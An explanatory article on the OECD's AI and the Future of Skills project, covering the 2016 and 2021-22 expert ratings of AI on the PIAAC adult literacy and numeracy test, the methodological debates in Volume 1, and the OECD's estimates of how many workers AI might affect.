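# The OECD's AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1 (2021), and the expert ratings of AI on adult skills tests

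## The adult skills test and the 2016 pilot

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, runs an international test of adults' everyday skills. In 2016, and again in 2021 and 2022, it asked computer scientists to judge, question by question, whether AI could pass that test. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) is part of this work but contains no new ratings. It is a technical report from the first stage of the AI and the Future of Skills (AIFS) project, which the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation began in 2019 to measure AI against human skills. The report reviews which skills and tests to use for that comparison.

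The ratings are in two other publications. Eleven computer scientists produced the first set in a 2016 pilot. Stuart Elliott, who later led the AIFS project, wrote up the pilot in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017). The second set, collected in 2021 and 2022, is in *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). The foreword to Volume 1 dates the pilot to 2017, the year of Elliott's report. The 2023 publication gives figures for 2016 that differ from Elliott's because it counts the same votes differently.

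### What the test asks

The test is the Survey of Adult Skills, known as PIAAC after the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies. It covers people aged 16 to 65. According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, a chapter of the 2023 publication, the first cycle ran from 2011 to 2018 and reached about 250,000 adults in 39 countries and economies. It tested them in literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers.

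The literacy questions test reading but not writing. They use texts that adults meet at work and at home, such as job postings, web pages, newspaper articles and emails. Easy questions give a few sentences and ask for one piece of information, often in the same words as the text. Medium-difficulty questions use longer or denser texts, and the reader has to draw inferences and ignore irrelevant material. Hard questions may use several long texts in which wrong answers are as prominent as the right one, or ask the reader to weigh the evidence for a claim.

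The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* describes a literacy question of medium difficulty that shows a short newspaper article on a financial topic with two bar charts. Each chart ranks ten countries on a different financial indicator. The respondent has to name two countries whose values on one of the indicators fall within a given range. They can do this without reading the article, by choosing the right chart from its title, finding the bars in the range and reading off the countries.

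The easiest numeracy questions involve counting, sorting, whole-number arithmetic and simple percentages such as 50%. Medium-difficulty questions take two or more steps and may involve decimals, fractions or a basic reading of statistics. In the hardest questions, respondents must combine different kinds of mathematical information, for example about chance, spatial relationships or change over time, and the information may be abstract or embedded in a longer text. The OECD has published a sample question from the upper part of the middle range, in which respondents click on one or more of the time periods listed at the left of the screen. The OECD classifies it as a test of interpreting and evaluating information.

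In the third part of the test, respondents use email programs, spreadsheets and websites. In one task, they sort replies to a party invitation into existing email folders. In a harder one, they use several emails and an unfamiliar web application to solve a problem with scheduling meeting rooms, then tell others the outcome.

### One scale for questions and people

PIAAC places questions and people on the same 500-point scale. A question's difficulty score depends on the proportion of respondents who get it right, and a person's proficiency score depends on how many questions they answer correctly and how hard those questions are. A person has a 67% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty score equals their proficiency score. The OECD's *Reporting the results of the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* gives the example of someone who scores 300 in literacy. This person answers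 correctly 67% of the time on questions of difficulty 300, 95% of the time at 250 and 28% of the time at 350.

The OECD divides the literacy and numeracy scales into levels to make the scores easier to read. Level 1 starts at 176 points, Level 2 at 226, Level 3 at 276, Level 4 at 326 and Level 5 at 376. Scores under 176 fall in a band below Level 1. The levels describe both questions and people. A person in the middle of a level answers roughly 67% of that level's questions correctly, and a person at the bottom answers about half.

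The table gives the OECD's estimates for literacy.

| Adult's literacy score | Level 1 questions | Level 2 questions | Level 3 questions | Level 4 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (middle of Level 1) | 78% | 27% | 6% | 2% |
| 250 (middle of Level 2) | 92% | 63% | 26% | 9% |
| 300 (middle of Level 3) | 97% | 90% | 68% | 29% |
| 350 (middle of Level 4) | 99% | 98% | 92% | 65% |

An adult in the middle of Level 2 thus answers 92% of Level 1 questions correctly, 63% of Level 2 questions and 26% of Level 3 questions. An adult at Level 1 answers 78% of Level 1 questions correctly, so the 67% rule is only approximate for whole levels. Being "at Level 2" describes how often an adult succeeds at each level of difficulty, with success falling as the questions get harder. Such an adult still gets some questions at or below Level 2 wrong and some above it right.

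This makes the test attractive for measuring AI. If experts can estimate the share of questions a machine would answer correctly at each level, researchers can look for the human profile closest to the machine's. The comparison works best if the order of difficulty is roughly the same for machines as for people, which is a strong assumption.

### How the pilot worked

Earlier studies of automation had mostly judged whole occupations. In a prominent study that the OECD reviews in Volume 1, Frey and Osborne asked AI specialists to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, based on one-line descriptions of the tasks involved. Such descriptions give little information about how difficult a task is. A test question is more specific because the expert sees the text or chart, the question and the required answer, and can work out what information a machine would have to process.

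The pilot's 11 computer scientists came from fields including natural language processing, reasoning, commonsense knowledge, computer vision and machine learning. Social scientists who study AI's effects on the economy had recommended some of them, and other computer scientists had recommended the rest. They received the test materials in advance and met for two days at the Russell Sage Foundation, a social science funder that also supported the study. Several social scientists, including the economist Frank Levy, also reviewed the questions, but the computer scientists gave the ratings, answering Yes, Maybe or No to whether AI could solve each question in the three skill areas. Three of the computer scientists also rated what AI would be able to do in 2026.

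The experts had to imagine a system taking the test rather than testing a real one, because in 2016 there was no reason to expect that anyone had built a system for PIAAC questions. Their instructions limited the imagined system to current techniques, meaning those that the research literature already covered adequately. A research team could spend at most one year and USD 1 million adapting these techniques to the test. The team might train the system on relevant examples, or code in knowledge about particular vocabularies or types of chart.

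The allowance excludes systems that would need a scientific breakthrough but includes techniques that had worked in the laboratory and had not yet reached the workplace. Elliott was chiefly interested in those techniques because they could change the demand for skills in the near future. But the allowance also requires experts to guess how much a year of well-funded engineering would improve existing techniques, in addition to knowing what those techniques can already do.

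The group had only two days for this. The OECD later acknowledged that discussion of a particular technique often went no further than someone mentioning a relevant research article, and that the group could not work towards a full shared understanding of what computers could do.

### The results

Elliott took the mean of the experts' ratings on each question, then averaged those means across the questions. This can be called the average rule. Suppose ten experts rate two questions, and six say Yes to the first and two say Yes to the second. The means are 60% and 20%, so the average rule gives AI a score of 40%. The 2023 publication instead counts a question as solvable if most of the experts who gave a Yes or No said Yes, which gives 50% in this example.

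The average rule has the advantage of using every expert's opinion. Its weakness, according to the OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*, is that a score near 50% may reflect a split between confident optimists and confident pessimists rather than an expectation of middling performance.

The experts in the pilot often disagreed. In numeracy, leaving out the Maybes, Jerry Hobbs's ratings averaged 98% and Jim Spohrer's 91%, while Art Graesser's averaged 21% and Ernest Davis's 19%. On the average numeracy question, 74% of the experts who gave a definite answer agreed with the majority. This share fell from 84% on the easiest questions to 64% on the hardest. Three or more experts answered Maybe or Don't know on about half of the numeracy questions and roughly 40% of the literacy questions.

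In a blog post about the study, Elliott concluded from these ratings that computers were close to Level 3 in both literacy and numeracy, a level that 89% of adults do not exceed. Elliott's main estimate was for workers in OECD countries and covered all three skills together. Of these workers, 13% used the skills every day at a higher proficiency than computers, 62% used them every day at a proficiency that computers were "close to reproducing", and the remaining 25% did not use them daily at work. About five in six of the daily users therefore had no clear advantage over the imagined machine.

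Some of the OECD's own summaries overstate the pilot's results. In the foreword to Volume 1, Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, wrote that AI had already outperformed most people on basic information processing tasks. The experts in the pilot often disagreed and were often unsure, but on average they thought that a system could come close to that standard if somebody spent the money to build it.

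Elliott was cautious about the implications for employment because the study covered only one set of skills, and many jobs also require common sense, expert reasoning, vision, physical movement or dealing with other people. New production technologies often take a decade or more to spread, and some never do, so the full effects of computers' 2016 capabilities would probably take several decades to appear. Elliott still expected demand to fall for workers whose literacy, numeracy and computer skills were no better than a machine's, with lower wages for some and fewer jobs for others. More schooling in the same skills did not seem sufficient, because no country's education system had brought the vast majority of adults above the level that computers were approaching.

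### Two objections from within the pilot

The pilot also exposed two problems with using a human test to measure a machine. One is overfitting, which means doing well on particular test questions without having the wider ability they are meant to measure. People usually take PIAAC without having trained on its questions, so a good score is reasonable evidence that they could also read other articles or interpret other charts. But the test has a limited number of questions, and developers can build a machine specifically to answer them. According to Volume 1, developers can often train a computer for a specific task without making it able to perform a range of similar ones.

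The development allowance makes this harder to rule out. Training a system on relevant examples is a legitimate way to adapt it, but if the examples resemble the test closely enough, the system may learn little else. With a year and USD 1 million, developers might build a program that finds the right bars in the two financial charts but fails on a chart with a different layout. A Yes from an expert who has such a program in mind is much weaker evidence of AI's literacy than a Yes from one who imagines a system that can read charts in general.

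The other problem is that a question may test something different in a machine. Designers of human tests take for granted abilities that nearly all adults share, and machines may lack them. The pilot's best example is a numeracy question that asks respondents to count packaged bottles in a picture. Adults find this very easy. What appears to be the same question, which the OECD lists as "Bottles", has a difficulty score of 129, far below the start of Level 1. Yet the experts gave AI their lowest rating on it. The packaging hid too much of many bottles for a computer vision system to recognise them, though the counting was no obstacle.

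A No on this question is therefore a fair prediction that AI would fail the task, but a misleading measure of its numeracy. A single level would also describe a machine's performance less well than a person's, because an adult who can handle Level 3 numeracy will almost never fail to count bottles, while the machine the experts had in mind might. Some experts proposed first listing the capabilities each question requires and then rating AI on each one separately. This would have separated seeing from counting, but the OECD did not adopt it for the later round because the experts would first have had to agree on a set of categories and on which ones each question needed.

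## What Volume 1 examined and recommended

The 2016 pilot covered three skills with a single test, and Volume 1 prepared the AIFS project to extend the method to the full range of skills people use at work. In the foreword, Schleicher called the volume part of the first steps towards a "PISA for AI". PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, is the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, which governments use to compare their school systems. An AI version would repeat the same measurements over time, so policy makers without technical training could follow what machines can do.

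The volume grew out of an online meeting on 5 and 6 October 2020. The OECD asked psychologists to present how their fields classify and test human skills, with sample questions, and asked computer scientists to explain how they evaluate AI. The participants then wrote most of the 20 chapters. Their views sometimes conflict, and the OECD kept the disagreements in to inform later decisions.

### The case against rating whole occupations

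Nóra Révai, Mila Staneva and Abel Baret of the OECD wrote the opening chapter, which explains why the project wanted new measures. Much of it concerns Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment*, which came out in 2013 and appeared in a journal in 2017. Its best-known result is that 47% of US jobs are at high risk of automation, as cited in IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018).

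Frey and Osborne first named three kinds of work that computers could not yet do, which they called bottlenecks: perceiving and handling things in unstructured surroundings, creative work such as composing music, and social work such as negotiating. They assumed that computers could do everything else. AI researchers then labelled the 70 occupations as automatable or not, using task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Next, Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks. For example, "originality", which describes how far an occupation requires unusual or clever solutions, represented creative work. They estimated how the nine variables related to the labels and used the result to calculate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations in *The Future of Employment*, about nine in ten of which no expert had judged.

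The results therefore depend on the 70 labels, and Révai and colleagues found several faults with them besides the short task descriptions. To label a whole occupation, an expert has to understand both AI and the design of jobs, and Révai and colleagues thought that nobody understands both. It was also unclear how the experts weighed essential tasks against minor ones, and whether they considered abilities such as vision and common sense, which occupational databases may leave out because all healthy adults have them. Frey and Osborne used only the occupations the experts were most confident about, and did not report how much the experts agreed.

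Other economists had already criticized a different part of Frey and Osborne's method. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, rejected the assumption that technology automates whole occupations instead of single tasks. Using PIAAC's data on what individual workers do, they estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk. Nedelkoska and Quintini, in the OECD working paper that IZA World of Labor reported on, also estimated the risk job by job and found fewer jobs at risk than Frey and Osborne had. But both teams reused Frey and Osborne's labels for the 70 occupations, so the drop from 47% to 9% came from better information about jobs, with no new information about machines.

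Révai and colleagues saw two advantages in rating exact test questions instead. First, experts should agree more often, because they make fewer assumptions about a specific question. Second, large samples of people have taken tests such as PIAAC, so researchers can compare the ratings with the skills of workers of different ages and occupations, and use the comparison to think about occupations that do not exist yet. The second argument was stronger, since the pilot's experts had often disagreed and so gave the first only weak support.

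### Abilities, occupations or school skills

The psychologists disagreed about what to test. Patrick Kyllonen of the Educational Testing Service, an American test developer, recommended starting from cognitive abilities. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have spent a century using these correlations to work out which abilities lie behind the scores. A widely used result is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which has three layers: a general factor at the top, roughly ten broad abilities below it, and about 80 narrow ones at the bottom. One broad ability is spatial. A test of it asks people to imagine painting a wooden block red, cutting it into 27 smaller blocks and counting those with exactly one red side. (There are six.)

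For machines, Kyllonen would drop some of the broad abilities and add emotional intelligence and collaboration. Tests of processing speed, for example, consist of easy questions and measure only how fast they are answered, so they would reveal little about AI. The approach has a practical advantage because the US Department of Labor already rates more than 950 occupations on 52 abilities, many of them similar to those in the model. If experts rated AI on the same list, researchers could compare AI's abilities with those each job requires.

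Phillip Ackerman, a psychologist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought it was wrong to start with intelligence tests. Psychologists designed them to predict who will do well in school or training, and a high score does not show that someone can do carpentry or medicine. Potential is even less informative for a machine, because a processor and a robot arm could in principle do a wide range of work but can do none of it without the right software. Ackerman preferred the exams that people take to get an occupational licence, because these test the work itself. New York's exam for barbers, for instance, includes combing the hair and tapering it at the nape. He conceded that such exams usually establish only minimum competence. If a person and a machine both pass, the exam does not show which is better.

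David Dorsey and Scott Oppler of the Human Resources Research Organization, an American research body, also wanted to start from occupations, but they worried about the amount of work. O*NET lists nearly 1,000 occupations, and they assumed that a typical professional exam has 160 questions, so rating AI on every exam would take about 160,000 judgements. Most of these would not apply to other occupations. For example, one question for car mechanics is about what causes a flapping sound near the front of an engine. Knowing whether AI can answer it is little help in judging whether AI could do an accountant's job. General descriptions of skills apply across jobs more easily, but they are vaguer.

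They proposed testing how much detail the project needed. They would pick one occupation from each of O*NET's 16 career clusters, which would cut the exam questions to 2,560, and have experts rate AI on these questions and on O*NET's more general descriptions of tasks, activities and skills. If both sets of ratings led to the same conclusions, the project could use general ratings for the remaining occupations. If not, it would have to continue exam by exam.

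Samuel Greiff and Jan Dörendahl of the University of Luxembourg argued for using education tests to assess AI. These tests cover school subjects such as reading, mathematics and science, as well as skills used across subjects, such as problem solving. In a problem-solving question from PISA 2012, students get a simulated air conditioner without instructions. They try out three controls to discover how each affects temperature and humidity, draw the connections in a diagram, and then bring both to target levels. The computer records every step, which Greiff and Dörendahl valued because the record could show where an AI system goes wrong as well as whether it fails.

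They also recommended tests with many questions, so that a result would not depend on the content of a few. The two recommendations are hard to combine, because simulated tasks take a lot of work to develop and few exist. PIAAC's literacy and numeracy questions have a well-established scale, but an expert's Yes or No on such a question does not show the steps a machine would take.

### Why human tests can mislead

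Greiff and Dörendahl wanted to use AI's test answers to judge its underlying skills, as test designers do with people. The computer scientists doubted that this inference would work for machines. José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València gave intelligence tests as an example. With each new type of IQ problem, researchers needed less time to build a system that excelled at it, but the system could do nothing else. This was a clear case of the overfitting problem from the pilot.

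By 2019 AI programs were succeeding on standardised school science exams. Ernest Davis, one of the pilot's most sceptical raters, wrote that such a program might correctly answer what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but be unable to answer whether a watermelon can be folded. Examiners have no reason to ask pupils the second question. Davis also noted that a translation program could not answer a question in French, although a person who translates well from English into French presumably can.

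These programs are now several generations old, and their failures are weak evidence about current AI. The argument about inference still applies wherever a machine's combination of abilities differs from a person's. In those cases, a test score needs support from other evidence before it can count as a measure of a general skill.

Davis and Hernández-Orallo drew opposite conclusions about what to test instead. Hernández-Orallo wanted to measure abilities, because success at one task is a poor guide to success at the next. Computers surpassed the best humans at chess in the late 1990s but took about 20 more years to do so at Go, using completely different methods. Hernández-Orallo proposed 14 abilities that could apply to both people and machines, including navigation, planning and judging one's own reliability. Davis thought tests were most reliable when they covered a well-defined task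 in a particular workplace, such as finding signs of a given disease in medical images. Davis recommended that testers include flawed images and patients with some other, unusual condition, and look for strengths and weaknesses instead of a single score.

The dispute thus cut across the two disciplines. Kyllonen and Hernández-Orallo favoured abilities, while Ackerman and Davis favoured tasks closer to real work.

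Davis raised a further difficulty for the whole project, arguing that a machine can transform a job without having the abilities of the person who does it. Word processors largely displaced typists, yet they cannot feed paper into a typewriter, and the speed and error tests that employers used to compare typists are irrelevant to word processors. On this view, even a perfect comparison between AI and human skills might predict little about employment. Révai and colleagues were more hopeful, but they too treated measurement as a starting point and left the effects on work to a later stage.

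### Tests made for machines

Human tests may be unreliable for AI, but AI researchers already have tests of their own. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds reviewed their competitions and benchmarks, which are shared sets of problems that developers use to compare systems. Both measure real systems, whereas the pilot's experts had to imagine one. They also encourage progress, because researchers learn from one another's failures.

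Cohn's main example was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councillors, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The designers expected that a machine would need common sense to tell the difference. At a competition in 2016, no system got past a simpler preliminary round. Within a few years, language models were scoring about 90% on a standard set of these questions. Cohn attributed much of this success to statistical patterns in language, which the designers had hoped would not help. Cohn warned that once a test's criteria are public, developers may optimise for them instead of building more general systems. Keeping some questions secret helps, as does using several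 criteria that no single shortcut can satisfy.

Benchmark scores also lack a common scale, which makes them less useful for the OECD's purpose. Hernández-Orallo gave the example of 90% on an image recognition benchmark, 72% on a set of language questions and 570 points in the video game Pacman. Nobody can average these figures, and they do not show which adults a machine performs like. A test such as PIAAC allows that comparison, so the project had a reason to keep human tests despite the objections to them.

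Human tests and occupational databases tend to miss skills that people find too easy to mention. Ackerman gave the example of clearing tables in a restaurant, which people can do with little training because they already have the necessary skills, but which is especially hard for robots. Lucy Cheke, Marta Halina and Matthew Crosby divided these basic skills into spatial and social ones. They looked to the tests that psychologists use with animals and young children, who cannot take a written exam and whose basic skills psychologists do not take for granted.

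Crosby had already helped apply this idea in a competition called the Animal-AI Olympics. Developers trained their systems in a practice environment, and the organisers withheld the test tasks until training was over. This makes overfitting harder, though Hernández-Orallo warned that overfitting could return if such tests became common.

### Choosing and checking the raters

When no suitable AI system exists to take a test, experts have to estimate how one would perform. Eva Baker and Harry O'Neil advised the project on how to select tests and how to select and train the people who rate AI. The pilot's most optimistic and most sceptical raters differed widely, so the choice of raters can strongly affect the results.

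Dorsey and Oppler suggested that mixed groups of computer scientists, workplace psychologists and people who do the job in question give the ratings. They would check whether different groups gave similar ratings, but they did not regard agreement as proof, since a whole group can be wrong. Establishing that the ratings are valid requires comparing them with what AI systems do at work. They proposed including a few occupations where automation was already spreading, which would make this comparison easier.

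### The framework and the timetable

In the closing chapter, Elliott addressed these disputes with a framework that classifies tests by whether they were made mainly for humans or for AI, and by whether they measure a single capability or a whole task that needs several at once. Examples from the OECD volume fit the four combinations as follows.

| | Single capability | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
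| Made for humans | Counting the small blocks with one red side | New York's exam for barbers |
| Made for AI | A robot working out its own position | Driving a car or summarising a text |

The project would draw on tests of all four kinds. Its assessment would cover the full range of human capabilities relevant to work and life, the basic capabilities often missing from lists of human skills, and the tasks that people value in education, work and daily life. The OECD therefore did not have to choose between Kyllonen's approach, based on abilities, and Ackerman's, based on licensing exams, but the project would need far more testing than either approach alone.

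The project planned to spend six years developing the approach, starting with planning in 2019. After the 2020 meeting, it would try out different kinds of assessment in 2021. It would carry out a first systematic assessment across the full range of capabilities in 2022 and 2023, and in 2024 analyse what the results meant for work and education. It would then propose a regular programme for updating the measurements. The next volume, the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023), was still about methods for evaluating AI.

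## The 2021 round of ratings

In late 2021, 11 computer scientists rated AI on PIAAC's 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions. In September 2022, four specialists in mathematical reasoning also rated AI on the numeracy questions. Neither group rated AI on problem solving with computers, the third skill in the pilot.

Six of the 11 experts had taken part in the pilot: Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus, Art Graesser, Jerry Hobbs, Vasile Rus and Jim Spohrer. The OECD found the other five mostly through the pilot group's recommendations. They included Anthony Cohn and José Hernández-Orallo, who had both written for Volume 1. The experts again had to imagine a system developed with current techniques within one year and for up to USD 1 million, but those techniques now included large language models. According to the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*, the experts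 often had GPT-3 in mind. ChatGPT came out about a year after they gave their ratings.

### The procedure

For each question, the experts chose one of five evenly spaced percentages, from 0% (a confident No) through 50% (Maybe) to 100% (a confident Yes), or answered Don't know. The percentages measure an expert's confidence that AI could do the task, so 25% means that AI probably could not do it, not that it would succeed on one attempt in four. The experts could also explain each rating and name any parts of a task that AI could do. The OECD added the question about parts of tasks because of cases like the packaged bottles, where a machine could count but could not see what to count.

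The OECD used a modified version of the Delphi method. In a standard Delphi exercise, experts rate independently and anonymously, see the group's average ratings, and repeat the process until they agree. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant personalities, and the feedback lets experts learn from one another. The OECD allowed more contact than usual by giving the experts a mailing list and holding a four-hour online discussion ten days after the survey. Each expert received a handout comparing their ratings with the group's averages, and the discussion focused on the questions that had divided the group most.

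After the discussion, the 11 experts could change their survey answers, but none did. The discussion helped explain their disagreements but did not reduce them.

### The majority rule

To combine the experts' ratings, the OECD counted 0% and 25% as No and 75% and 100% as Yes, and ignored the Maybes and Don't knows. It classed a question as solvable if more than half of the remaining experts said Yes, left out ties, and reported the share of solvable questions.

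This majority rule can turn a narrow split into an extreme score. Suppose 11 experts split six to five in favour of Yes on every question. AI scores 100% under the majority rule and 55% under the average rule used in the pilot. If one of the six then changes to No on every question, the majority score drops to 0% and the average only to 45%. The majority score is easier to interpret when most experts agree, because one expert changing their answer would not then change the result.

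The OECD also tried giving less weight to the unsure answers of 25% and 75%, and counting a Maybe as half a Yes. The overall scores changed little, ranging from 80% to 83% in literacy and from 66% to 73% in numeracy. All of these checks still used the majority vote.

### The ratings

The table shows the results under the basic majority rule, with the OECD's estimates for an average adult in literacy.

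| Difficulty of questions | AI in literacy | Average adult in literacy | AI in numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 100% | 90% | 67% |
| Level 2 | 93% | 68% | 75% |
| Level 3 | 68% | 43% | 63% |
| Level 4 and above | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| All questions | 80% | 50% | 66% |

The literacy score of 80% corresponds to 43 of the 54 questions on which the experts reached a majority. On questions up to Level 3, AI scores almost the same as an adult in the middle of Level 3. On the hardest questions it scores closer to a Level 4 adult, but that score is based on only ten questions. Only about one adult in ten scores above Level 3 and would clearly outperform the imagined machine.

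AI's expected performance also depended on the kind of reading. Going by the experts' majority votes, AI would correctly answer 94% of the questions that ask for a piece of information in a text, 71% of those about how parts of a text relate, and 44% of those that ask readers to evaluate a text using their own knowledge. The OECD puts an average adult at 57%, 43% and 37% on the same three kinds, so the experts expected AI to do better on all of them, though only slightly on the last.

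Experts rated AI as able to answer 35 of the 53 numeracy questions (66%), compared with 57% for an average adult. But AI's results do not resemble those of any typical adult. AI scores 67% on the easiest questions, well below a Level 2 adult's 89%, yet performs like a Level 3 adult on questions at Level 3 and above. The numeracy ratings therefore do not fit the assumption that the same questions are hard for people and machines, although the literacy ratings mostly do.

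### How far the experts agreed

The experts agreed much more about literacy than numeracy. At least two-thirds of those who answered Yes or No agreed on 48 of the 57 literacy questions, but on only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions. Using only questions that met this stricter standard hardly changed the literacy results below Level 4. An even stricter version gives less weight to unsure answers, and the OECD considered the numeracy questions that met it too few to evaluate AI.

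The average majority was 78% in literacy and 62% in numeracy. About 13 of the 15 experts answered Yes or No on a typical numeracy question, and if all 13 had tossed coins, the average majority would have been 61%. Most experts had a firm view of the whole numeracy test, however, and were not guessing. Five averaged 20% or less across its questions, and at least four averaged 80% or more. The optimists and pessimists nearly cancelled each other out, so the 66% score does not reflect a shared belief that AI could answer two-thirds of the questions.

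The experts were also more certain of their ratings in numeracy than in literacy, but they did not agree with each other more. In numeracy, 12% of the ratings were "Maybe" or "Don't know", compared with 20% in literacy.

### Narrow and general readings

Much of the disagreement arose because the experts understood the task differently. Some thought they were rating systems built for particular test questions, while others thought they were rating a system that could handle any question of that kind, including ones not on the test. The OECD had told them to imagine one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions, but some experts still judged each question separately.

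The experts agreed that charts were still difficult for AI, but they split evenly on whether it could answer the literacy question with the two financial bar charts. The optimists argued that developers could train a system on enough similar charts to solve the question within the development allowance. The pessimists had in mind a system that could answer questions about graphs, images and other formats in general. They said that no such system existed and that building one would take breakthroughs well beyond the allowance.

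Experts split the same way on a Level 2 numeracy question. Test-takers see a salesperson's log of miles travelled and work out how much the employer should reimburse for the last trip. The answer is the miles multiplied by a rate per mile, plus a fixed daily amount for other expenses. Some experts gave a high rating because developers could train a question-answering system on similar tables. Others accepted that this might work for that question but gave a low rating because they doubted that a single system could solve all the numeracy questions.

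Two experts could therefore agree on what the technology could do but give opposite ratings. According to the OECD, both sides seemed to accept that a set of narrow solutions could pass the numeracy test and that AI still lacked general mathematical ability. The scores partly reflect how many experts chose each interpretation.

The same difference affected the literacy ratings, but less. Some experts thought a system could answer certain questions by finding the passage worded most like the question. Others thought a system would need to interpret the text's meaning, because only that would work for the whole test and for similar questions outside it. The experts found literacy easier to rate than numeracy because AI researchers already had tests much like the literacy test. The numeracy questions used more varied formats, and researchers had paid them less attention.

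Although instructed to imagine one system, the experts proposed different designs for the numeracy test. An optimist suggested training a separate program for each type of question and adding a classifier to send each question to the right program. This would count as one system, but the experts expected small changes in the questions to break it. Some pessimists preferred a single model trained on many tasks and formats together, and gave low ratings because that approach was still in development.

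To try to remove the ambiguity, the OECD gave the four specialists a fuller description of the skills and nine sample questions, and asked them to describe a system for the whole test before rating it. The specialists found the task clear but still disagreed. One was mostly negative, one was mostly positive, and two were in between.

This time the experts disagreed about how to treat the year of development that the instructions allowed. AI research on mathematics had advanced quickly since the first ratings, with language models such as Google's Minerva adapted to quantitative problems. Three specialists argued that AI was so close to solving the test that the imagined project would succeed in less than a year. The expert who gave the lowest ratings judged only current techniques, but agreed that AI would probably be able to solve the test within a year. Because the field was moving so fast,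 the one-year allowance had made ratings of current AI partly forecasts, and the OECD concluded that future instructions should allow less time.

### Whether AI had improved since 2016

Under the majority rule, AI's literacy score rose from 55% in 2016 to 80% in 2021. The OECD sometimes calls this 25-percentage-point gain a 45% increase, because 80 is 45% more than 55. The gain was largest at Level 4 and above, where the score rose from 20% to 70%. It was 20 points at Level 3 (48% to 68%) and 22 points at Level 2 (71% to 93%). On the easiest questions, AI's score was already 100% in 2016.

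In numeracy, the score fell by 14 points overall, by 19 points at Level 3 and by 35 points at Level 4 and above. The OECD called this decline implausible, since nothing suggests that AI had become worse at mathematics. Scores also fell under the average rule, though by less on the harder questions.

Changes in the group of experts are one possible cause. The pilot's two highest numeracy raters did not return, and four of the five lowest raters in 2021 were new, but so were the two highest. The OECD therefore looked separately at the six experts who took part both times. Their majority votes showed AI improving in numeracy, from 54% to 93% on Level 3 questions and from 20% to 60% at Level 4 and above. In literacy, their overall score for AI rose from 48% to 85%.

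The table shows the average numeracy rating each of the six gave, leaving out Maybes.

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |

Rus attributed the lower ratings in 2021 to assuming a much more general system than in 2016, not to AI getting worse. This change of interpretation had a large effect on the group's average, which rose by only 8 points, from 58% to 67%, but would have risen by 24 points, from 56% to 80%, without Rus. It had little effect on the results under the majority rule because the other five experts could outvote Rus.

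The comparison is therefore not a usable measure of change in numeracy. The OECD concluded from the discussions that AI's numeracy had probably changed little between 2016 and 2021. It also suggested that the pilot's experts had overestimated AI because so little research was available.

The literacy gain is more believable, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than the OECD suggests. The OECD used t-tests, which estimate how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be by chance alone. Researchers usually call a result significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05. The OECD called the literacy increase significant both for the full groups (t = 1.5 with 20 degrees of freedom, p = 0.08) and for the six repeat experts (t = 2 with 5 degrees of freedom, p = 0.05).

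These p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in one direction and so halve the p-value. Two-sided tests would give about 0.15 and 0.10. A one-sided test can be reasonable if researchers ruled out a change in the other direction beforehand, but the numeracy ratings show that experts' scores could fall. The OECD was also inconsistent, because its p-value of 0.65 for the six experts' numeracy ratings matches a two-sided test. Even with a one-sided test, the result for the full groups misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

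There are better reasons to believe that AI's literacy had improved. Five of the six experts who took part in both rounds gave higher literacy ratings in 2021. The exception, Rus, again had a more general system in mind. Language models such as GPT and BERT, which appeared in 2018, had also raised results on many direct tests of language processing. It is therefore fairly certain that AI improved, but less certain by how much. The estimated gain is 25 points for the full groups and 37 for the repeat experts, and both figures depend on the majority rule.

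### The estimate that AI could affect 59% of workers

The OECD combined the literacy ratings with PIAAC's data on workers to estimate how many people AI might affect. In the 39 countries and economies surveyed, 70% of workers used literacy every day at work. Daily users at Level 3 made up 27% of the workforce, and daily users below Level 3 made up another 32%. Since the ratings put AI at about Level 3 or higher, the OECD concluded that AI could affect the literacy tasks of both groups, or 59% of workers.

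This figure depends heavily on AI's exact level. If AI could match only adults below Level 3, the same calculation would give 32%. The OECD's range for numeracy is similarly sensitive, with 27% of workers using numeracy daily at Level 2 or below and 44% at Level 3 or below.

The measure of daily literacy use is also broad, since it counts any worker who does at least one of eight kinds of reading every day, such as reading instructions or emails. Workers' levels come from their own test scores, not from the difficulty of what they read at work. The 59% therefore excludes a Level 4 worker who reads only simple emails, even though AI might handle those emails easily, and includes a Level 2 worker who struggles with technical manuals.

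The OECD described three limits to the ratings. They concern what AI could do, but its use at work also depends on cost, investment, regulation and social acceptance. They cover only two of the many skills that jobs require. Because AI may be overfitted to the test, a PIAAC score does not mean that it can handle everyday reading and arithmetic as flexibly as an adult with the same score.

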